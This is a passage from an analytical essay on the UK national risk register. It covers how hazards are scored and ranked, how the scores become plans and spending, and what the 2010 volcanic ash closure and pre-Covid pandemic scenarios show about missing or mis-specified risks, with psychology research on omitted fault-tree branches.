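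The rise of war in the survey may well reflect real events. The fall of pandemics is harder to justify, since nothing suggests that new viruses have become much rarer since 2024. Two months before the survey came out, the British government had put a pandemic in one of the most serious cells of its risk matrix. People who plan for disruption in companies also seem to have lost interest in pandemics, since only 3.4% of those BCI surveyed named pandemics or other non-occupational disease as a top concern.

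Opinion surveys show what influential people worry about, and so which risks are likely to get political attention. They are poor evidence of how likely a hazard is. A compiler could also use them to look for hazards that score high in a register but low in the surveys, since planners are most likely to neglect those.

### What a rank leaves out

None of these methods alone shows how much it would cost to reduce a risk. Suppose flooding causes 50 expected deaths a year, and new defences costing £100 million would prevent 5 of them. Chemical accidents cause 10, and a £10 million alarm system would also prevent 5. Flooding ranks higher, so a government that worked down the list would build the flood defences first, even though the alarm system would save each life for a tenth of the price.

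A rank also hides how uncertain the score is. The UK gives each score a confidence rating and draws lines around the dot in each detailed entry to show the range, but the main matrix shows only the dot's position. "Digital resilience failure", one of the new entries, appears there with a significant impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. Infosecurity Magazine describes a range that covers nine of the 25 cells, with likelihood from 1% to over 25% and impact from moderate to catastrophic.

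Scores can change sharply between editions. Water infrastructure failure is now rated catastrophic, but in 2025 it was in the lowest impact band. Britain's water supply is unlikely to have become so much more fragile in a year, so the earlier score was probably wrong. Anybody who relied on it would have ignored what is now one of the country's highest-ranked risks.

Two parts of the same government can also disagree. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) was published in June 2026, a month before the register. It covers the next five years and uses a similar method. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%, one band higher than the register does. The scenarios may differ in detail, but a planner who sees only one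 of the documents won't know that the likelihood is in doubt. Before 2020, the UK's score for a new coronavirus was off by more than one band.

Finally, each risk is ranked as if it happened alone, so the matrix doesn't show whether one risk makes another more likely. The 2026 guide warns that a national power failure would quickly stop water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 2% over five years and the chance of losing the water supply is 6%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.12%. If a power failure cuts off the water nine times out of ten, the chance of both is at least 1.8%, which is 15 times higher.

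The government now requires the owner of each risk to show how chronic problems, such as climate change and reliance on global supply chains, make it worse. Links between acute risks are harder to record because there are so many. Respondents to the United Nations survey identified 705 connections between their 28 threats, out of a possible 756 if direction counts. A compiler would learn more by asking the owner of each high-ranking risk to name the three other entries it would be most likely to set off, with a rough probability for each.

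## Turning the ranked list into plans and spending

Officials use scores to decide which risks to look at first. Somebody then has to write a plan, buy equipment and train people to use it. The UK's entry for a national power outage is a good example, because almost every other service depends on electricity.

### From the entry to an owner

The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, an online entry from an earlier edition of the register, describes a total failure of the network that carries electricity across Great Britain in winter, when demand is high. Everyone without a backup generator loses mains power at once. Small pockets of customers get an intermittent supply back within hours, and a large share of demand can be met again within a few days. Full restoration takes up to seven days, but restoring critical services could take several months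 if the failure damages equipment. Great Britain has never had such a failure. In the 2026 edition, officials still rate it as unlikely but catastrophic, and have added lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero owns the risk of a power outage. Under the UK's lead government department model, the department that deals with a subject every day also arranges the planning, response and recovery for its risks. In an outage, the energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that runs the electricity system, to restore power, according to the UK Government's update to the Covid-19 Inquiry. Most of the harm would fall in areas that other departments run, such as hospitals and schools. Those departments would deal with the effects on their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate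 them.

### From planning assumptions to local plans

A hospital manager needs more than the word "catastrophic" to plan for an emergency. They need a planning assumption, which is a figure for how bad the emergency gets or how long it lasts. The government keeps a set of these, the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, based on its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The key figure for the hospital is seven days without mains power. If it has generator fuel for three days, it has to find fuel for the other four, so it needs a place on the list of priority users, a tanker driver it can contact without a phone network, and a depot whose pumps work in a blackout.

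Planners turn needs like these into required capabilities. The Cabinet Office entry lists fuel that can reach priority users quickly, communications that keep working, functioning emergency services, humanitarian help for the public, and the ability to restart the grid. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* describes a standard, due to take effect on 31 December 2026, that requires NESO to be able to restore 60% of national demand within 24 hours across all seven of its restoration regions, and all demand within five days. The hospital should still plan for seven days without grid power, because the target can be missed. If it is in a large city, it should be especially cautious, because the Cabinet Office expects power to return sooner in rural areas, where the network is simpler.

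Officials then check whether the capabilities exist. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published with the new register, describes an assessment of 23 response capabilities against the government's planning assumptions. For the first time, the government set up a team to challenge the results. The assessment is internal, so the public can't see which capabilities did badly.

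Exercises test whether the people and equipment work together. The government rehearsed a national power outage in Exercise Mighty Oak in 2023, and it plans one large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

England's 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, then do much of the work. Each writes its own register, and all of them give power cuts a high priority, according to the UK government's guide to the 2026 register. Other details vary by area. Cumbria, which is largely rural, also gives priority to maintaining fuel deliveries. Since 2024 the government has been assessing what the forums can do in particular emergencies, including disruption to fuel, electricity and telecoms. These assessments have helped departments find gaps between national and local plans.

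Local emergency planning is thinly staffed. A witness from the Emergency Planning Society, the field's professional body, told a UK Parliament committee that a council may have only two or three emergency planners and a large hospital trust only one. They have to prepare for every risk on the register. The government's Be Ready campaign encourages households to keep at least three days' supplies, but three days' worth would fall four days short in the worst-case power outage.

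The plan also relies on private companies. Officials can write into a national plan that an airport will switch to backup power, but the airport's operator has to decide to pay for it. In March 2025 a fire at the North Hyde substation cut off power to Heathrow and closed the airport for most of a day. The government later acknowledged that no rule across all sectors requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep running through a power disruption, as quoted in Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure*.

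### Which risks get a plan of their own

The UK government says that its lead departments plan for every risk in the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office has also written a central operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it should take over the response. All of these plans are supported by common-consequence planning, which means preparing for effects that many hazards share, such as power loss. Summaries of the UK's approach usually simplify this to specific plans for high-scoring risks and common-consequence planning for the rest.

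The extra central plan depends more on a risk's impact than on its overall score. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), the government describes catastrophic risks as the highest-impact crises, which affect the whole system. A national power outage qualifies despite its low likelihood. This is sensible because the likelihood of a very rare event is usually the least reliable estimate in its entry. But it also makes a mistake in the impact score matter a great deal. Officials moved loss of drinking water into the top impact band only this year, so its earlier score would not have marked it as needing a central plan.

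The table compares six risks from the government's guide. A "yes" marks an effect the guide describes, and a "maybe" is a judgement about what could follow. The last column gives an example of something the shared preparations would not provide.

| Hazard | Loss of power | Loss of water | Mass casualties | Staff absence | Supply failure | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National power outage | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Power stations that can start without the grid |
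| Pandemic | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A vaccine for the new disease |
| Water supply failure | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Spare parts for large pumps and mains |
| Major flooding | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Flood barriers and rescue boats |
| Terrorist attack in a public place | No | No | Yes | No | No | Armed police |
| Sabotage by a hostile state | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Protection for undersea cables |
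| **Hazards with "yes" or "maybe"** | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | |

Reserves of essential goods and arrangements to cover for absent staff would help with five of the six hazards, water tankers with four, and backup generators with three. Extra hospital capacity appears to help with all six, but partly because the label covers different needs. Hospitals need surgeons and blood within hours of a bombing, but oxygen and isolation rooms for months in a pandemic. A planner should check that two hazards need the same equipment and skills before counting them together.

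Sharing makes a capability more likely to be useful. Suppose that the chance of a city losing its water over five years is 6% from a failure in the water system itself, 3% from flooding, 2% from sabotage and 1% from a national power outage. If these are independent, the chance that the city needs tankers at least once is

1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 11.5%

If power stations that can start without the grid are needed only in a national outage, the chance of needing them is 1%. They could still be worth buying, because without them a blackout of a few days could last for weeks, and tankers would be a poor substitute.

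A hazard needs a specific plan if it requires something in the last column that nobody could improvise in time, or if it would overwhelm the shared capability. The government's guide warns that the standard response to a water failure may not cope if hundreds of thousands of customers lose their supply or if the failure lasts for weeks, and that officials might then consider evacuation. A hazard also needs a specific plan if the general one would make matters worse. For example, sheltering people together in a sports hall, which is the right response to a flood, would be dangerous in a pandemic.

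### Does listing a risk lead to preparation?

Severe space weather is a useful test because it has long been on the register and has not yet caused a disaster in the UK. It consists of bursts of particles and radiation from the sun that can disrupt satellites, aircraft and power supplies. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reviewed the country's preparations in March 2026. The Office says the risk was first listed in 2011, a year earlier than the date in the minister's answer mentioned above.

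Since listing the risk, the government has paid for better forecasting, for which the Met Office now has a good international reputation, and has begun to collect and rehearse departments' response plans. But the National Audit Office found that, after 15 years, it was still unclear who was responsible for what, and the government had not decided how much damage it was willing to accept. Exercises had been limited, and central government officials did not fully know whether each sector meant to use a specific plan or a generic one. This weakens the case for relying on common consequences, because nobody can tell whether the generic plans are good enough without knowing which sectors intend to use them.

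A high rank does not guarantee the right preparation either. Pandemics were in the top tier before 2020, but the plan was for influenza.

There is little public evidence that rank affects spending. The government's guide places each risk on the matrix but doesn't give it a budget. London Business News' *Britain is dangerously exposed* reports that the Cabinet Office, defending its record in November 2026, pointed to more than £1 billion for pandemic security and a large home defence exercise planned for 2027. Pandemics and conflict are both among the most significant risks in the guide, so money and attention seem to go to the highest-ranked risks. However, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine would probably have drawn both even without the register.

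Drinking water could provide better evidence, because new analysis raised its impact score. If spending on it rises over the next few years without a disaster to prompt the increase, that would suggest the score made a difference. Researchers could make the same comparison for other risks that moved sharply between editions.

The link between scores and exercises is clearer, because officials have made it a rule that a risk becomes a priority for the national exercise programme if its impact increases substantially in an update. Exercise PEGASUS, which the government calls the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, had three main days in autumn 2025, and its early findings went into a pandemic strategy published the following March. But large exercises are slow to organise. The 2026 matrix has six entries in its catastrophic row, so rehearsing each one once would take six years at one exercise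 a year.

### One department or the centre?

The Covid-19 Inquiry objected to how the UK assigns responsibility for risks. Its first report, in July 2024, recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. A health department can plan for hospitals and vaccines, but it has little power over schools, borders or wages. The Inquiry also called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity". Baroness Coussins, who chaired a later House of Lords inquiry, quoted the phrase with approval.

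The government accepted half of this. The Cabinet Office now co-leads each whole-system risk and co-chairs several of the boards that oversee these risks. The boards can pass problems up to a committee of ministers created in 2024. But the departments keep their lead role, because the government argues that they have the expertise and the relationships with their industries, and that people wouldn't be sure whom to contact if the Cabinet Office duplicated their work.

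This argument is persuasive for the cause of an emergency, because the energy department deals with NESO all the time and a central team would have to build those contacts from nothing. It is less persuasive for the effects. If our hospital runs out of fuel on the fourth day, the health department, the energy department or the Cabinet Office might be responsible, and each could reasonably have expected another to notice. Having two leaders for a risk helps only if it is written down which of them decides what. The central operational plans are supposed to do this, but they are also internal, so outsiders can't check.

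The National Audit Office's findings on space weather suggest that unclear roles are a problem for more than the handful of catastrophic risks. A compiler can reduce this problem by naming one owner for the cause of each risk and an owner for each major consequence. For the power outage, the consequences with owners would include disruption to hospitals, water, fuel and telephones.

### Plans for one emergency at a time

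The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, published on 16 November 2026, makes the broader criticism that current plans are largely out of date. The committee's reason is that they deal with a single emergency, such as a power outage or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or set one another off. Coussins gave The National the example of a cyber attack that causes a power cut, which stops transport and then empties the shops.

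The committee thinks a few concentrated supply chains make this worse. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food bought in UK supermarkets. The UK imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin antibiotics from China and has had no antibiotic factory since 2025. A planner who worked only from a list of hazards could miss these facts because they are not events.

The committee wants a Cabinet minister who is responsible only for resilience. It also wants local resilience forums to have legal status and steady funding, and organisations to have a legal duty to test themselves regularly. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), which summarises the recommendations, also lists a single national strategy and regional centres to connect national decisions with local work.

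The government does more about cascades than the criticism suggests. The power outage entry describes a cascade that includes the loss of water, sewage, gas, fuel and telephones. The Cabinet Office has compared existing plans with the likely knock-on effects to find missing capabilities. According to the government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security*, officials encourage policymakers to look for linked and compounding risks at every update. The guide to the 2026 register advises companies to consider how their plans would work if power and water failed at the same time.

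Despite their name, the eight "linked scenarios" in the 2026 register are probably not a direct answer to the committee. The count of entries discussed earlier suggests that they are extra versions of a single risk, such as different kinds of flooding. A set of flood scenarios helps a planner prepare for different floods, but it doesn't show how a flood leads to a fuel shortage.

The committee therefore seems right about plans but less so about assessments, where officials already describe many of the connections. Exercises are a good place to close the gap, because Mighty Oak and PEGASUS each started from one emergency. Long emergencies make a second one quite likely even when the two have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a pandemic lasts two years, and there are ten other serious emergencies, each with a 2% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, the chance that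 at least one of them strikes during the pandemic is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

An exercise on a long emergency should normally include a second emergency. The organisers of a pandemic exercise could add a flood halfway through, when a third of the rescue crews are ill and the usual shelters are unsafe. This would also test the local planners, since the same two or three people would have to run both responses.

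Planners can start from each catastrophic risk and ask which services would fail next, how long their reserves would last and what depends on them. For the hospital, these questions lead in a few steps from electricity to fuel, and from fuel to the depot and the phone network. This is more practical than planning for every pair of risks, because there are thousands of pairs, too many to write a plan for each.

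### All-hazards policy and where it fails

Some people would put much less weight on individual entries. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* reports that an earlier House of Lords committee argued that the government should work towards general resilience instead of trying to forecast and reduce separate risks. Sepasspour, who in 2023 counted which global catastrophic risks are named most often, makes a related case for "all-hazards" policy that addresses all such risks together.

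A food reserve would be useful in several global catastrophes because they would cause the same shortages. The government can build one without knowing which catastrophe is most likely, a question on which experts and superforecasters disagree widely. A minister may also find it easier to defend spending on food reserves than spending on preparations for a supervolcano, because the reserves would help in a bad harvest too. They also give some protection against hazards that nobody has put on the list.

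But a large enough catastrophe can destroy the shared capabilities. Common-consequence planning usually assumes that most of the country, or most of the world, still works and can help the part that doesn't. A country with 500 emergency generators to lend can easily supply 50 sites cut off by a flood, but only 5% of the 10,000 sites cut off by a national outage. In a severe pandemic, the sick will include doctors, drivers and engineers whom every other plan depends on. International help has the same limit. If a solar storm damaged transformers on several continents, the affected countries would all need the same spare parts.

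How long a catastrophe lasts matters as much as its size. A three-month food reserve would get a country through a failed import season. After a nuclear war or a giant eruption, smoke or ash might reduce harvests for years, and the reserve would only postpone the famine. Governments would need ways to produce food with little sunlight. They would have to develop these methods beforehand, and the methods are almost useless after an ordinary flood or power cut.

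All-hazards policy also does more for response and recovery than for prevention. Stockpiles and well-prepared hospitals can't prevent an asteroid impact or a missile launch. For a catastrophe that few people would survive, prevention may be the only part of the plan that works, and it has to address a particular cause. A government should therefore buy the shared capabilities first, because it will use them most often, and then fund separate work on each hazard that could overwhelm them.

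## What happens to hazards missing from the list

Apart from shared reserves such as food and generators, nearly everything in emergency planning, including owners, exercises and specific plans, starts from an entry on the list. A government can be caught without the right entry, or without the preparations that should follow from it, in four ways:

- nobody thought of the hazard
- somebody considered the hazard and dropped it
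- the hazard is on the list, but under the wrong scenario
- the hazard is on the list under a reasonable scenario, but nobody has prepared for it.

A government can be unprepared for a disaster because officials never identified the hazard, because they identified it and then deleted it from the list, or because it stayed on the list for years without adequate preparation. These failures are easy to confuse afterwards, since the public sees an unprepared government each time, but they need different remedies. A wider search for hazards can help only with the first.

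### Signs before the event

Checking the entries in a list of hazards doesn't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators in about 1930, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An official in 1960 could have checked every entry in a risk register and found no mistakes, even though this hazard was missing.

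Compilers have to rely on indirect signs that a hazard is missing, such as its appearance in another country's register only, or evidence that surprises specialists. A panel of outside experts wrote the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2023) in about 2011, and the Covid-19 Inquiry later published it. The review warns that experts often reject surprising evidence because their profession thinks the event too improbable. Experts also struggle with risks that fall between fields. The panel suggests asking how reliable and independent the sources of a surprising report are, and whether they partly confirm one another.

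A hazard dropped from a list is much easier to find than one that was never on it, because anyone with access to the old and new editions can compare them and ask why the entry was removed. The specialists most likely to object to a removal may not have that access.

The wrong scenario is harder to spot because the hazard has an entry, a score and perhaps a plan. A reviewer can look for the assumptions the plan depends on and change them one at a time. For example, a plan that relies on isolating people with symptoms will fail against a disease that people spread before they feel ill. Reviewers can also study near misses, which the Blackett panel recommended that the government include in its risk reviews. Near misses occurred years before both of the disasters described below.

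Lack of preparation should be the easiest failure to detect, because an auditor can ask to see the plan and count the equipment. The Government Office for Science also describes reverse stress testing, where planners look for the point at which their current measures begin to fail. It warns that an organisation may assess a risk, plan for it and consider the problem solved, then be surprised when the event happens years later.

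### The ash cloud of 2010

In 1982 a British Airways jet flew into ash from Mount Galunggung in Indonesia. All four engines stopped, and the aircraft glided until the crew could restart them. The Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) cites this flight as evidence that the danger of ash to aircraft was well known. Some earth scientists told the society that they had been warning the UK government and others for years that Icelandic eruptions could cause major disruption, and felt that hardly anyone had listened.

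In 2009, officials removed aviation disruption caused by natural hazards from the UK's classified National Risk Assessment. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed the airspace over the UK and much of Europe for about a week. Airlines cancelled 100,000 flights, which directly affected more than 10 million people, according to the University of Reading (2021). The disruption cost airlines about $1.7 billion and the world economy about $4.7 billion, according to a case study for REF, the UK's national assessment of university research.

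The closure lasted so long partly because nobody had settled how much ash an aircraft could safely fly through. The existing guidance was to avoid visible ash. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, told MPs in the *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2011) that airspace had stayed closed while engineers worked out what concentration was acceptable.

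Miller's committee reported in March 2011 that the government had dropped the risk despite warnings from earth scientists (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). The committee complained that it had received no explanation, and it suspected that communication between the government and earth scientists had broken down (Smulian, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, 2011). Miller later said that he hadn't been able to find anyone who would admit responsibility for the decision.

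It is less clear whether scientists opposed the removal itself. Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies* reports that they did, but the Geological Society mentions only their general warnings. Because the assessment was classified, many of them may not have known about the removal. Miller was certain that volcanologists would have been "knocking at the Minister's door" if they had seen the change.

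It was just as hard to establish who was responsible for the lack of preparation. According to SASIG (2010), a group of local councils with an interest in aviation, the committee asked Lord Adonis, the Transport Secretary during the crisis, why Britain had been so unprepared, and he said that was a question for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Miller had also expected the CAA to put the evidence together and advise the Cabinet Office. But because the hazard was not in the assessment, no department was formally responsible for asking the CAA for advice.

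The committee was most concerned that the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir John Beddington, had so little to do with the assessment. It recommended that officials should not complete an assessment until he was satisfied with the science, and that an independent scientific committee should review it. Ministers accepted some of these recommendations, including the review committee. Beddington admitted in BBC's *Sir John Beddington* (2011) that volcanic events should have been on the register and that "we failed to predict that it was a likely event". In 2020 he told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that his office's role in the assessment had been "really very minor" when he started, and had grown only after he complained as various emergencies occurred.

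Another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011. By then regulators had guidance based on forecasts of how much ash was in the air, with the highest band starting at 4 milligrams per cubic metre, and airlines could make a safety case for flying through some of it. Airlines cancelled 900 of the 90,000 flights due in Europe over three days, or 1%, according to the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace*. The 100,000 cancellations in 2010 would be nearly half of a week's traffic at the same rate of 30,000 flights a day.

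The guidance accounts for only part of the difference. The ash from Grímsvötn was also coarser and fell out of the air sooner, and the eruption was over within days. Still, engineers and regulators produced the first usable ash limits within about a week of aircraft being grounded in 2010, so they could probably have produced them before Eyjafjallajökull erupted.

The committee was a little too confident in claiming that the government would "undoubtedly" have coped better if it had heard the scientists' concerns. An entry in the assessment would have given an official a reason to ask how much ash an engine could take, but it might not have produced an answer. Engine makers had little to gain from committing to a figure while aircraft were flying normally, and space weather was on the register for years while basic questions about it remained open.

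The register now includes volcanic ash, but an entry based only on the 2010 eruption would have missed gas-rich eruptions. In 1783 the Icelandic fissure Laki released huge amounts of sulphurous gas, which researchers link to about 20,000 extra deaths in England. The 2017 register covered both ash-rich and gas-rich eruptions, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*. Officials who add a hazard after a disaster should ask how the next one might differ.

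### Two disease scenarios before Covid-19

Nobody had dropped pandemics from the assessment. Influenza was the highest civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the Covid-19 Inquiry that she chairs, examined what officials had assumed about it and about other new diseases. Each assessment had two scenarios:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: casualties |
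|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, even though lockdowns and vaccines had held the number down. That was over 1,100 times the 200 deaths the 2019 assessment gave for an emerging disease, and just over a quarter of its figure for influenza.

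The low figures came from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. It killed nearly a tenth of those known to have caught it but spread much less easily than Covid-19. Sir Mark Walport, Beddington's successor, told the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that people with SARS were mainly infectious when they were sickest, which made it easier to control. The Department of Health took its scenario from experts who had advised in 2013 that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Without an estimate for a larger outbreak, the department used a small one as its scenario.

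The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. For influenza, assessors left out the effect of any countermeasures, so half the population fell ill. For the emerging disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak, so it stayed small. Planners therefore had no scenario for a disease like Covid-19, which would spread around the world but could be slowed by large-scale testing, tracing and isolation.

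The likelihood estimate was narrow too. A briefing for Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018 put the chance of pandemic flu at 3% a year, because there had been three such pandemics in the twentieth century. That count excluded HIV, which has killed 40 million people. A longer record might have included a coronavirus pandemic. Hallett notes that the "Russian flu", which began in 1889 and killed about 132,000 people in the UK, may have been caused by a coronavirus that now usually gives people colds.

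### Was the gap foreseeable?

Hallett concludes that a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable, and that leaving it out was a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit. SARS had already spread between countries, and a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. She disagrees with the witnesses who told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have expected it.

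Hallett reached her judgement after 225,000 deaths, so hindsight may have influenced it, but some of the evidence against the officials dates from before the pandemic. British scientists had already identified coronaviruses as a danger that needed attention, and in September 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a report on preparing for a deadly respiratory pandemic of any kind. Officials could have considered this danger without predicting Covid-19, by asking what would happen if a disease like SARS spread more easily. Hallett accepts that influenza is still the greatest danger, as experts throughout the Western world had advised, and that it would have been unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale.

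The Inquiry recommends that the UK stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. It wants assessors to consider a wider range of scenarios and the effect of measures that might prevent or reduce the harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering gave the government similar advice in 2021, and added that likelihood should not be the main reason for prioritising a risk.

A single scenario can also lead people to expect too much harm. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials briefed journalists on a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The official UK death toll was 457. Miller's committee found that the public took the worst case for a forecast, and many people later thought the government had exaggerated.

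Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a fair objection to writing several scenarios for every risk, since three for each of 130 risks would mean 390 assessments. It is a much weaker objection for the few risks that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Two extra scenarios for each of the six catastrophic entries in the 2026 matrix would add only 12 assessments.

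The choice of scenarios matters more than the number. Three influenza pandemics with 100,000, 400,000 and 800,000 deaths would all need roughly the same plan. Scenarios would be more useful if they differed in ways that change the response, such as whether people are infectious before they have symptoms. Several scientists told the Inquiry that planners should consider every route of infection, which would include food and water, insects, and touch as well as the air.

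The government's 2022 assessment contained more generic scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, which Hallett welcomes as a start. But the main figures in the public register have hardly changed. The 2016 influenza scenario had 750,000 deaths among 30 million cases, a death rate of 2.5%. Officials have widened the entry's name to cover other diseases, but the pandemic scenario in the 2025 register has the same death rate and the same share of people falling ill.

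### Would influenza have gone any better?

The evidence suggests that the UK was not ready even for influenza, so planning for the wrong scenario was probably not the main problem. In 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of one. The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. Health and social care ran close to or beyond full capacity in normal times. In 2018 Northern Ireland's health department warned in its own risk register that the sector might be unable to respond to any emergency. It did too little about this, and the Inquiry heard that the reason was a lack of resources.

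The influenza scenario may have been limited to what the health service could manage. Miller told Parallel Parliament that the reasonable worst case in 2009 assumed that 2% of infected people would die, a figure based on the 1918 pandemic. Bird flu kills a much higher proportion of the people known to have caught it. His committee heard that the National Health Service could not plan for such a disease, so officials kept the 2%. A department may have to limit what it pays to prepare for, but it should record the more dangerous scenario and say that it has no plan for it.

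There may have been no plan for the emerging disease. According to successive assessments from 2008 to 2019, the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry repeatedly asked for it but received only interim plans that health agencies had written in 2003 and 2014. The 2014 plan was for MERS and for internal use only. Hallett isn't satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Any official with access to the assessment could have found this out before 2020 by asking for a copy of the plan.

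The objection is right that a better scenario would not have been enough. Hospitals would have needed spare beds, staff and protective equipment in either kind of pandemic, so the wrong scenario doesn't explain why these were short. It does help to explain why the UK had no testing and tracing system that it could expand quickly, because planners saw no use for one in a pandemic that they assumed would infect half the population anyway. South Korea had no better means of predicting Covid-19, but after its MERS outbreak it changed its rules to make approving new tests and tracing contacts easier, and it used both changes within weeks in 2020.

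### Why a missing branch is hard to notice

Well-informed people made mistakes about both ash and Covid-19 even though they had a list of risks. Psychologists have found that using a list may contribute to such mistakes.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail, divided into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimate how many would fall under each branch. Other people saw the same tree with three of the named branches missing. The table gives the average answers.

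| Branch | Full tree | No starter, ignition or vandalism | No battery, fuel or other engine problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | *8%* | *47%* | *61%* |

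Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change how often cars fail, so "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points, the share people had assigned to the starter, the ignition and vandals. It rose by 6 points, and in the other version by 15 instead of 53. People mostly spread the missing failures over the remaining branches.

The researchers then drew people's attention to what the tree might have left out, but this helped only partly. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing part, although they knew that ignition systems fail. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo found a similar bias in 1988 when they asked hospitality managers what could go wrong with a restaurant.

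Some of the effect has less worrying explanations. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that the branches have vague boundaries, so people stretch the remaining ones to cover the missing causes. Somebody who can't find "starting system" may reasonably put a bad connection to the starter under "battery". People may also assume that whoever drew the tree included the most important causes, which is wrong in an experiment only because the researchers removed branches on purpose.

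Either explanation is a concern for people compiling a risk register. British officials stretched a category in this way when they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. Readers also have more reason to trust an official list than volunteers have to trust a diagram of a car. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category would make a gap visible in principle, but these results suggest that people would assign it far too low a probability.

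### Naming a hazard makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Others saw this category "unpacked" into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and estimated each separately. The researchers did the same for unnatural causes, unpacked into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

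On average, people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes when these were presented as one category, but the estimates for its three parts added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the parts added up to 53%. Each category covers the same deaths as its three parts, so the estimates should have matched. Tversky and Koehler argue that people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, and "homicide" brings to mind cases that "unnatural causes" does not.

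Doctors also assign less probability to diagnoses that aren't listed separately. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Some doctors saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option an average probability of 50%. The others saw the same list plus three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69%. In a clinic, that difference could affect whether a doctor orders another test.

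A hazard without its own entry in a register will therefore probably seem less likely than it is, even to readers who accept that the list is incomplete. This also complicates the earlier problem of splitting, because dividing a risk can lower its scores while making readers think the overall danger is greater.

Unpacking raises estimates but does not always make them more accurate. About 92% of the deaths actually had natural causes and 8% did not. Unpacking therefore made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones, where even the single estimate was four times too high.

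The effect can also reverse. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave a lower estimate for "disease" when the question listed less typical examples, such as cirrhosis, plus any other disease. A compiler who illustrates a broad category with far-fetched examples may make the whole category seem implausible to readers.

### How an old list hinders a new search

The experiments so far concern how people judge a finished list. Lists can also affect people earlier, when they are trying to think of hazards.

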